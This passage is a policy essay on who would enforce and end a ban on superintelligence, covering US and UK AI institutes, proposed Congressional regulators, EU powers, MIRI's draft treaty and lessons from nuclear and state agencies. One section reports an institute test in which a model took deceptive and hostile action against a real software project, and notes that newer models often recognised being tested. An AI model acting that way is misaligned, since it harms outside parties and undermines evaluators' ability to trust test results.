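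Overseers with security clearances may also come to share the agency's outlook. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing, and its members became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear programmes. Other legislators lacked the information to challenge them.

A reviewer who disagrees can lose access. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the commission's main scientific advisory committee in 1949, when it advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission revoked his clearance in 1954, officially because of his character and associations with communists, but the hearings had dwelt on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair. Scientists who advise on an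 AI ban would be safer from such pressure if a court or the legislature controlled their clearances, and if they could publish their conclusions even when they had to withhold the evidence.

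## National AI institutes and the regulators proposed in 2026

Britain and the United States each have a civilian institute that tests the most advanced AI models and, unlike the NSA, publishes much of what it finds. Neither institute can license or forbid anything, but in late 2026 members of Congress proposed three regulators that could. None of these bodies would enforce a ban on general AI, so they are better evidence about who sets an AI agency's mission than about how an enforcer would defend a ban.

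### Two institutes and their new names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute gave up little in practice. Kyle said its work would not change, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In July 2025 it helped launch a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which most people would consider part of AI safety. The institute then had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

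The American change went further. The Biden administration had created a US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He didn't need a vote because, as FedScoop points out, Congress had never formally authorised the institute. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept the institute's tests for cyber and biological risks, and also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign rules on American companies. That September CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, and Lutnick publicly celebrated the result.

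In both countries a minister announced the new mission and the agency adapted to it. This pattern counts against theories in which agencies set their own direction, including Niskanen's. It fits better with the finding by Boin and colleagues that American agencies do best when they follow their sponsor's lead. The British staff kept some control, since they continued their alignment research under the new name.

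The next change of direction also came from political leaders. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, until Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026.

An agency skilled at winning new work might have gained most from this. Instead, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By December, the force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

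Plans for CAISI in Congress also kept changing. A June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act would have given it a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) that month would have created a Center for AI Security and Innovation, with the same initials. In July, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, gave the main regulatory tasks to a new official and did not mention CAISI.

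### A test that went wrong

In July 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model took deceptive and hostile action against a real software project outside the test. The institute had reported the incident by early September, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) listed it among several incidents involving AI agents. In October the institute published a longer account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which said that no harm had resulted and described what happened when researchers replayed the scenario.

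Publishing the report went partly against the institute's interests, because its own test had caused the kind of behaviour it exists to prevent and critics could use the report to argue for restricting its work. But people outside the institute knew what the model had done, so it could not easily have kept the incident secret. A frightening incident also helps the institute justify its budget for research on such incidents.

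The follow-up is better evidence of candour than the first disclosure, because some of its results were reassuring. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario. The institute added that these models more often said they were being tested, so they might not behave as well in real use. Officials who wanted only to raise the alarm or only to limit the damage could have left out the finding that did not suit them.

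### Three bills in Congress

None of the three American proposals is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Lori Trahan | Private organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
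| MONITOR Act, introduced in December | Adam Schiff | Private organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating the enforcement body that a ban would need. It would let CAISI, which had "Safety" in its name until 2025, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development. CAISI could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

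*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, describes the regulator proposed in the July version of the bill. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that assess developers. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The commerce secretary alone would appoint this official, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. An official who depends so heavily on one politician would find it hard to defend a policy that the politician wanted to drop.

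The July version also limited the new official's power to expand the rules. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but never lower it. This is a simple defence against an agency that wants more companies to supervise. But the office could still grow if the under secretary left the threshold unchanged, because more companies would cross it as chips became cheaper. The ban on lowering the threshold would also stop the office from covering smaller models that better algorithms had made dangerous.

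Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that builds its own successors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Legislators have said more about what these regulators could do than about when to close them. Roll Call (2026) reported a three-year sunset clause in the Great American AI Act draft, but it applied to the override of state laws, not to the regulator. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and rules that adapt as the technology changes, but do not mention an end date. Hashim and colleagues' main complaint about the bill is that it would start too late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

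A permanent AI regulator is easier to justify than a permanent ban, since companies would keep building AI that needed testing. An end date would matter more for the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of progress, because the officials who set those limits would probably also advise on whether to keep them. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's rules in court, but judges mainly consider whether the agency has followed the law, while Congress decides whether the law is still needed.

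### What the European Commission can already do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has some of the powers that the American bills would create. EU legislators hurried to add rules for generative AI to their AI Act in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, test models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the MONITOR Act's proposed regulator, it does not approve each model before release. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

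The Commission can also change the amount of computation above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, currently 10^25 operations. Legislators gave it this power for five years, but the power renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. By contrast, the Civil Aeronautics Board would have survived its end date only if Congress had acted.

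By August 2028 the Commission must also report on whether its AI Office, the unit that enforces these rules, has enough powers and whether it needs stronger ones and more resources. The act does not require the Commission to consider whether the office could manage with less. If an AI ban copied this clause, each review would invite the body that employs the inspectors to recommend expanding their office.

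In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, although it had championed the law. National authorities would have enforced most of those rules, so the delay would have reduced their work more than the Commission's. The same proposal would have given the Commission's AI Office more systems to supervise. But the Commission was also under heavy pressure from companies and member governments to simplify its rules, which may explain the delay better than any plan to gain power.

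### Two arguments against a central regulator

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that people tend to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation. His examples include the printing press, the elevator and comic books. He thinks legislators and officials cannot gather enough scattered, fast-changing information to write good detailed rules for AI. The largest companies will help shape the rules, because each has a lot at stake while the cost to everyone else is spread thinly.

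Dickinson adds that agencies that avoid formal rulemaking rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which make them less accountable. An AI inspectorate could do the same, gradually widening a ban through guidance on what counts as general AI, without the legislature ever voting on the change.

He would rely instead on general laws about fraud, injury, contracts and crime, which courts can apply to any technology. These laws might work well when a chatbot defames someone, but they would not work for human extinction, the danger that a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent, because no one would be alive to sue.

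Dean Ball, a policy researcher, shares much of this distrust but wants some oversight of the leading AI companies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law punished only harmful uses, the police would have to pursue every case, and the developer would have little duty to prevent more frauds.

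Ball objects to giving the job to a single government agency. He draws on public choice economics, which studies how officials, lobbyists and politicians respond to their own incentives. A regulator with less expertise than the companies it oversees will tend to defer to them. But technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, so he is at least as worried about other groups. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could lose income to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby against it. They might ask it to require that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, but fears they will pass the conflicts to the regulator instead.

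This argument is mainly about outside pressure rather than officials protecting their jobs, but under a ban the two could reinforce each other. An inspectorate that wanted to keep the ban would find allies in professions that feared replacement, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission found allies in the railways.

Ball proposes instead letting several private bodies, licensed by the government, compete to oversee AI companies. Companies would join voluntarily and in return get protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse of AI. The private testing organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills resemble part of this plan.

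Private bodies would earn their income from the assessments, so they would have a reason to defend the assessment requirement. They would also have a reason to be lenient, since companies could take their business elsewhere. Ball proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But competition among verifiers is poorly suited to a ban on superintelligence, because a single careless verifier could let through the project that the ban was meant to stop.

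### Whether weakness is the likelier failure

Ball also says Congress might not fund the regulator, which is a reason to worry less about it becoming too powerful. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls introduced in October 2022, but by his account the bureau never received enough money to enforce them and still used outdated computer systems. A ban on general AI would depend on similar enforcement work.

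*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same case against the bill's July version. That version created the under secretary in one line of its definitions section, authorised no money for the office, gave it no special power to hire experts and let it charge only limited fees. The essay also notes that CAISI had just lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

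In comments on another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute adds that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing, because there are only about five leading laboratories to cover.

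The recent record supports these critics. Ministers rewrote the missions of both national institutes, and the American one still had no secure legal basis after two changes of policy. But the institutes are only three years old and have no licensing powers to defend. The Interstate Commerce Commission was more than 30 years old when it turned to the railways for support, so the weakness of today's AI bodies is poor evidence of how a well-funded inspectorate would behave in 2050.

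A weak agency could also prolong a ban. Suppose an inspectorate receives 200 applications a year for research licences but has enough staff to review only 50. After four years, 600 applications are waiting, which is 12 years of work. Some of those experiments might have shown that the ban could safely end. This could happen even if nobody at the inspectorate wanted the delay and its officials asked the legislature every year for the staff to clear it. A legislator who suspected them of empire-building would be inclined to refuse.

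## The technical body in a draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a ban on superintelligence includes a design for an agency that would have a ban to defend, unlike today's AI institutes. The plan is a draft treaty that MIRI's governance team released in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published a shorter conference version in July 2026. The full draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and sets out who would run the ban, who would test whether it was still necessary, and who would have to agree before anyone could relax it.

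### Two governments and a technical staff

The draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council, which at first consists of the United States and China, is the sponsor. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves surprise inspections. The technical body is the main enforcement body. Its staff track chips, coordinate inspections, test models and decide which research is too dangerous to allow. The council appoints the director-general who runs it.

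The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. Other states can join the treaty and perhaps later the council, but MIRI's *Summary* says that the council may never have more than two members. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty is easier to adapt if few governments have to approve each change. That is true as long as those governments agree, but the existing rules stay in force when they don't.

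An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It gave the work to an International Superintelligence Agency, whose 15-member council could settle most questions by majority vote.

### Powers that could prolong the ban

Under Article III, the director-general can immediately change the limits on training, the number of chips people may keep unmonitored and the boundaries of forbidden research if "inaction poses a security risk". This is mainly a power to tighten the rules, since an official could seldom argue that a strict limit threatened security. But an urgent change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The director-general can also create new divisions, as Niskanen's budget-seeking official would want to, but the council decides how much money is available to staff them.

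The staff could do more to preserve the ban by not updating the technical body's list of permitted training techniques. Under Article IV, any training run above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on that list. Either government can veto an addition, but neither can veto the staff's failure to make one, even if a laboratory has invented a safer way to train models. The two governments could jointly order the change, but someone would first have to convince them that it was worth making.

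The technical body can also halt a training run that shows worrying behaviour until it judges the run safe, and the draft sets no deadline for that judgement. In the earlier draft, a new run was approved by default if the agency did not respond within thirty days, although the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. The later draft dropped this default, so every run above 10^22 operations needs explicit permission.

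The research division has similar discretion under Article VIII. It sorts restricted research into work it monitors and work that nobody may do, and it can propose moving the boundary. It would probably have to rule on some alignment experiments, because a method that makes models follow instructions better can also make them more capable.

Article IV also allows exceptions for activities that the director-general considers safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Some of these could exceed the 10^24 limit. With exceptions, the public would give up much less under the ban, which is a good reason to grant them. Exceptions would also create allies for the technical body, because a company with an exception that its competitors lacked would have a reason to defend the system, as American truckers with valuable certificates once did.

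Under Article VII, the technical body leads development of better monitoring devices, which could replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they expect that fitting it to existing chips could take another one or two. Inspectors might therefore no longer be needed in every large data centre after three to seven years. But the technical body would also judge whether the devices were good enough, and its staff could keep finding flaws in them. Many of the flaws would be real, since the devices would have to resist skilled government hackers.

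Article XIII gives the staff their greatest influence over when the ban ends. They choose and carry out the tests, and the results inform any change in the limits. MIRI explains that the details are secret by default, but the director-general may publish them if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. An alarming result would easily meet that condition, but it is harder to argue that publishing a reassuring one would reduce that risk, so the public might hear mostly about alarming results.

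### What limits the staff

The American and Chinese governments would see much more than the public. Article X forbids the technical body to filter or withhold information from them, and both would run their own checks through their intelligence agencies. Few sponsors in the earlier cases were so well informed. If the staff exaggerated a danger, either government could look at the original test results. Independent scientists and most other member states could not, because the body must protect commercial and state secrets.

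A director-general serves four years and can serve one more term, so nobody could run the technical body for as long as the 32 years Anslinger ran the narcotics bureau. The council can dismiss a director-general early, but because it acts by consensus, a single government could block the dismissal. Article III sets no limit on how long other staff may serve, whereas chemical weapons inspectors usually have to leave after seven years.

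The council's members would pay the whole regular budget and decide its size, so the technical body could not fund itself with fees from the companies it supervised, as the American tea board partly did. However, a government could cripple the body by refusing to pay. Laboratories would also still need the body's permission for exceptions and its approval of new techniques.

These checks apply to the international staff but barely to the national officials who would work beside them. The inspectors who approve each training run represent the United States and China. Under Article IX, every member state also needs a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. Such an agency would have its own budget and mission, and the treaty sets no term for its leaders. An American inspectorate that wanted to keep its work would only have to persuade its own government to veto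 a change, without misleading anyone at the technical body.

In their commentary on Article XIV, which covers revisions, Scher and colleagues support careful review partly because "overzealous actors" could otherwise impose misguided rules that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit. They also see the treaty's ability to resist short-term pressure to relax its limits as a strength. The consensus rule serves both aims, since it stops the staff from adding permanent restrictions that either government opposes and protects every restriction already in place.

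### Raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25

Suppose the ban has lasted eight years, and tests suggest that training with up to 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), ten times the limit, would be safe. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the drafters want people to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. It also acknowledges that too low a limit would waste a huge amount of value. By that standard the limit should rise, but four things would have to happen before a laboratory could use the higher limit.

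1. The technical body gathers evidence about models larger than the treaty allows.
2. The director-general proposes the increase.
3. Neither the United States nor China vetoes it.
4. The laboratory submits its code and data, uses only listed techniques, and gets written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

The evidence would be hard to get, because Article XIII provides for tests only on new models trained within the limits. Officials could also study older models, 50 to 100 of which had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Or the director-general could allow a larger experimental run as a safety test, unless a government vetoed it. Otherwise, officials would have to infer from small models what a larger one could do.

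Such inferences are currently unreliable. Researchers can predict how a model's errors in guessing the next piece of text will fall as training grows, but they cannot tell from those errors whether the model could, for example, carry out AI research by itself. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks reliable forecasts might become possible if a ban stopped progress in both. The technical body could then judge a higher limit in the eighth year better than anyone can today.

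If the evidence were good but the director-general refused to propose an increase, the two governments could still amend the treaty themselves. They would need to agree and to know that the evidence existed, and Article X should ensure that they knew. A reluctant director-general could therefore only delay an increase that both governments wanted.

Even if everyone at the technical body favours the increase, one government can block it, and Article III does not require it to give a reason. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China might therefore expect American companies to gain more from a higher limit and veto it even if it accepted the safety evidence, which would leave the limit at 10^24. Permanent members of the UN Security Council had the same power to keep the Iraq inspections going.

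The voting rule strongly affects whether a justified increase passes. If each government would accept the increase 70 per cent of the time, and they decided independently, the later draft's two council members would both approve it 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A majority of the earlier draft's 15-member council would approve it about 95 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because real governments often vote in blocs, but no single state could have blocked the change. Enlarging the later draft's council would make relaxation harder, because every new member gets a veto. With five members, the chance of approval would fall to 17 per cent.

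The same veto can stop the technical body from lowering a limit for more than thirty days. If algorithms kept improving despite the research controls, a deadlocked council might keep safe training above the upper limit illegal while unsupervised training below the lower limit grew more powerful.

### Whether the draft has an exit plan

Even a much higher limit would not end the ban, because Article I forbids superintelligence outright and Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. Ending the ban would take an amendment, which takes effect as soon as the council agrees. The United States and China could therefore end it together, and no other member state could stop them. This makes the ban formally easier to end than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where any member can block an amendment.

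Other members have little power to start the process. They can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. They can also attend a review conference every three years. The conference's task is to check that the treaty is achieving its purposes, and it need not consider whether the ban is still needed.

A state cannot escape the ban by withdrawing either. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every group of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. The drafters have good reason to make leaving this hard, since one state's departure could restart a race. But a government convinced that the danger has passed therefore has to persuade the council.

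Some researchers who would prefer to keep developing AI slowly, under government control, object that the draft has no exit plan. They add that alignment researchers need capable models to experiment on, so the ban would slow the research needed to lift it. Defenders reply that the treaty creates a body that can relax the rules when somebody produces convincing evidence of safety. They see little point in specifying that evidence now, since people will know much more later.

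The critics are right that the treaty's articles set no conditions for lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest some, but only in their explanation of the treaty. An appendix sketches two final stages, in which the world first solves the problems of superintelligence and then builds it safely. The draft therefore has a goal and a procedure for amending the rules, but no test of when the world is ready and no deadline for proposing one. Leaving the test open is reasonable while nobody knows how to prove an advanced system safe, but it also gives an international body the wide discretion over timing that worried Bostrom.

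The omission is common in treaties. Finke surveyed eight comparable cases, including the main nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specified conditions for ending the agreement entirely. Finke also warns that someone might spend resources to keep an AI agreement in place after safe development became possible, but does not single out the agency's staff. For example, if the limits could rise only after a period without AI accidents, people who wanted to keep the ban could cause accidents.

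Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would need the member states' approval. Finke gives the states this role because the organisation alone might set conditions that were too strict or too lax. If the states could not agree within the five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

The main difference from MIRI's draft is that when governments disagree, MIRI's ban continues, whereas Finke's would apparently expire unless they at least agreed to extend it. A government that wanted to resume the race could then reject every proposed condition and wait for the ban to expire. Finke accepts that a fixed date has another drawback, since companies confident the treaty would not be renewed could use its last years to prepare for a rapid build-up.

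## Ways to reduce an enforcer's stake in the ban

MIRI's draft treaty and Finke's alternative mostly limit what an AI inspectorate's staff could decide. A sponsor could also reduce what the staff would lose if the ban ended, by changing the agency's duties, lifespan, terms of employment or funding source. Governments have tried each of these changes at other agencies, with mixed results.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

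From 1954, the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage nuclear power as well as regulate its safety. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how these duties conflicted in 1956 over Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The commission, whose chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, granted the construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped.

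By the early 1970s, critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission was too lenient, while utilities thought it was too slow. According to NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law splitting the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a research agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over the rest. Wellock and Boyle (2025) write in *Atomic Fission* that both successors survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

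The split did not change the staff's outlook at once. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential inquiry found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top" of the NRC. The NRC then became much stricter and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The accident seems to have changed the NRC's conduct more than the reorganisation did.

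The industry then made the opposite complaint. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power takes the blame for accidents but not for useful reactors that never get built, so it may refuse too much. In a 1994 study commissioned by utilities, 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests.

But the delays began before the split, when the regulator still had a duty to promote the industry. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Orders for new reactors had also slowed before the 1979 accident, and cheap natural gas did much to end a revival in the 2000s. These facts weaken Matthew Barnett's claim that American regulators effectively banned nuclear power.

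For an AI ban, it would be more useful to separate inspecting laboratories from judging whether the ban is still necessary. MIRI's draft gives both jobs to one technical body. An office that only tested whether the ban was still necessary would have no inspectors to protect, but it would have its own interest in further tests. It would also lack some of the inspectors' practical knowledge unless the two offices shared secrets, and sharing them would give each office more influence over the other.

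### A duty not to refuse too much

In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its mission statement. Regulation must be efficient and "not unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear power, according to the requirement quoted in an NRC staff paper. The statement the NRC (2025) approved the following January describes the agency as protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Congress can now treat a needless license refusal as a failure to carry out the agency's mission.

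In May 2025 President Trump went further by ordering the NRC to revise all its rules within 18 months and to set deadlines for licensing decisions. Reviews have since become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of a TerraPower reactor in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. By the end of November 2025 the NRC had completed 30 of the 36 tasks it was tracking under the act, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025).

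The gains cannot all be credited to the new mission, because Congress also lowered fees for advanced reactors and made hiring easier, and the White House was pressing for quick decisions. The gains may not last. The NRC expects many more applications, and GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, recommends that the agency improve how it assesses its future staffing needs.

Shorter reviews do not show that the decisions are good, since a mistake about safety might take years to appear. According to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents are under revision. The letter questions whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has properly assessed the combined effect of these revisions on safety and independent oversight.

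Some of the changes also weaken the separation that Congress made in 1974. In October 2026 the NRC made it easier for companies to rely on the Energy Department's earlier approval of a demonstration reactor, even though that department promotes nuclear power. The next month the NRC narrowed the work of the advisory committee that had objected to Fermi 1. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on novel designs and important safety issues. Its chairman supported the change. NIH had similarly narrowed its gene therapy reviews. Still, Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors, warn that the NRC must remain visibly independent.

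A similar duty would suit an AI inspectorate's decisions about tool AI and small research projects, where the inspectorate could correct a mistaken approval. Applying the duty to decisions about lifting the ban on superintelligence would be riskier, because pressure to approve quickly could lead to a mistake that nobody could correct.

### An end date every twelve years

Since 1977 Texas has set end dates for most of its state agencies. An agency closes on its date unless the legislature passes a law to continue it, for up to 12 years at a time. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency first evaluates itself. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then has its own staff check whether the state still needs the agency. These staff can attend closed meetings and read confidential files, much as reviewers with clearances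 could under an AI ban.

The commission counts 603 reviews. The legislature abolished 42 of the agencies and programmes reviewed outright (7 per cent) and merged 54 or transferred their work (9 per cent). The other 84 per cent continued, though a few, such as river authorities, were never at risk of closure.

If every agency were reviewed once every 12 years, a 7 per cent chance of abolition at each review would equal about 0.6 per cent a year. Including mergers and transfers raises the yearly rate to about 1.4 per cent. Lewis found a rate of 3.8 per cent for newer federal agencies, most of which had no end date. The comparison is rough, because state licensing boards do different work from federal agencies and Texas can also close agencies between reviews, but it does not suggest that regular end dates make closure common.

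Boin and colleagues found mixed results for federal sunset clauses. At the state level, Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. By 1990, about a third of these states had repealed or suspended theirs, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney.

Texas has had more success in removing individual rules. In two recent legislative sessions it ended 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. But its alcohol laws stayed largely unchanged from 1935 until a review in 2018–19, although the sunset process was more than 40 years old by then. A review date gives legislators an occasion to drop an outdated rule, but doesn't require them to do so.

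An AI ban could not copy the Texas criteria exactly. State law lets reviewers of occupational licences consider only "present and recognizable harm", not "speculative threats". A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent something that has never happened, so it would fail this test at its first review even if the danger were real.

Automatic closure could also end enforcement without anyone having judged that this was safe, if a divided legislature let an AI inspectorate expire without a backup law. In 2025 the Texas legislature passed neither of two bills to continue the Texas Lottery Commission, so the agency closed. A separate law moved the lottery to a larger department and gave it a new end date in 2029. Congress avoided much of this problem with airlines by giving each of the regulator's powers its own end date and naming who would take over the remaining tasks.

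### Jobs after the ban

Officials who mainly fear for their jobs have less reason to resist closure if they know where they will work next. The law that closed the Civil Aeronautics Board transferred its employees along with their tasks. Texas law only requires the closing agency and the state's employment department to make a "reasonable effort" to relocate displaced staff, which may not reassure someone whose only expertise is in checking AI chips.

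The sponsor of an AI ban could guarantee each inspector two years' pay when the ban ends. This would be a one-time cost of $300 million for 1,000 inspectors paid $150,000 a year. If Bostrom is right about how many lives superintelligence could save, that is a small price for avoiding even a short unnecessary delay.

Governments have also paid people to finish early. The Energy Department's 2000 contract for cleaning up Rocky Flats, a former nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, paid the contractor more if it closed the site sooner and at lower cost. The contractor shared some of its bonus with workers and finished in 2005, more than a year ahead of schedule. The early finish left some workers just short of qualifying for retirement benefits.

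Outsiders could test the soil at Rocky Flats and see that the buildings were gone. They would find it harder to check a claim that superintelligence had become safe, so a bonus for ending an AI ban early would give inspectors a reason to dismiss real dangers. Paying the same amount no matter when the ban ended would avoid this.

The sponsor could also promise inspectors the job of monitoring the single AI project that MIRI's team imagines after the ban. But inspectors would then have an interest in recommending an end to the ban only on terms that required a lot of monitoring. Limiting how long inspectors can serve, as is done for chemical weapons inspectors, avoids that problem because most staff would expect to leave before the ban ended.

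### A place in a larger department

A department with many duties can survive the end of one of them. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which took over the lottery, also regulates barbers and driving schools. After its 2020–21 review, the legislature ended 29 of its licences, and the department kept the rest. If an AI inspectorate belonged to a department like this, its staff might still fear closure, but the department head advising the government would have much less at stake.

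The drawback is that the inspectors would have to compete for attention and money. The same Texas review found that decades of taking on new or troubled programmes had stretched that department's capacity. A department that promotes the technology industry might neglect the ban, while an intelligence agency might keep too much of the evidence about it secret. The department could also go on enforcing the computation limit after the inspectorate closed.

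### Money from cases and seizures

An agency that keeps the money from violations has a direct reason to find them. The best American evidence comes from asset forfeiture, in which police take property they link to a crime, often without a conviction. In 1984 Congress let federal agencies keep much of what they took and give local police up to 80 per cent of the proceeds from joint cases.

In a 1990 memo, the attorney general told federal prosecutors, "We must significantly increase production to reach our budget target." The Supreme Court later quoted the memo as evidence of the government's financial stake in forfeiture. Few documents from the agencies in this history connect enforcement to a budget so plainly.

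The economists Brent Mast, Bruce Benson and David Rasmussen estimated in 2000 that laws letting local police keep seized assets raised drug arrests by about 18 per cent. In 2007 Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found that local governments took back part of this money by cutting other police funding when seizures rose. Police responded to the amount they had left after these cuts, so a government that funds an enforcer can weaken the incentive without changing the forfeiture law.

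Congress wanted police to pursue drug dealers, and extra arrests are not necessarily bad, but forfeiture made some targets more profitable than others, regardless of how dangerous they were. In 2015 New Mexico began requiring a conviction for forfeiture and sent the proceeds to the state's general fund. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, later found that crime there had not risen relative to neighbouring states.

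An AI inspectorate that kept the money from fines or from selling confiscated chips would have a financial reason to pursue rich companies over minor technicalities and to keep the ban. Its sponsor could send this money to the general budget instead.

Licence fees create a weaker version of the problem. In 1990 Congress told the NRC to recover at least 90 per cent of its budget from fees, and the NRC bills companies for its reviews by the hour. Congress still sets the total budget, so a slow review does not directly increase it. But the NRC has little financial reason to hurry, and Trump therefore ordered it in 2025 to cap fees to enforce deadlines.

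Funding an AI inspectorate from general taxation would remove these incentives, but it would also make it easier to weaken the agency by cutting its budget. Fixing the budget for several years at a time would give the agency some protection. The sponsor would then need an emergency reserve, since the number of covert projects might rise faster than the budget.

### The danger of weakening the enforcer

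Most of these measures make an enforcement agency less attached to its work, which could also make it less effective. If inspectors expect their agency to close, the most employable may leave first. Their replacements may want a few years of experience before joining an AI company, and may avoid offending potential employers. The agency may also stop training people in skills that take years to learn.

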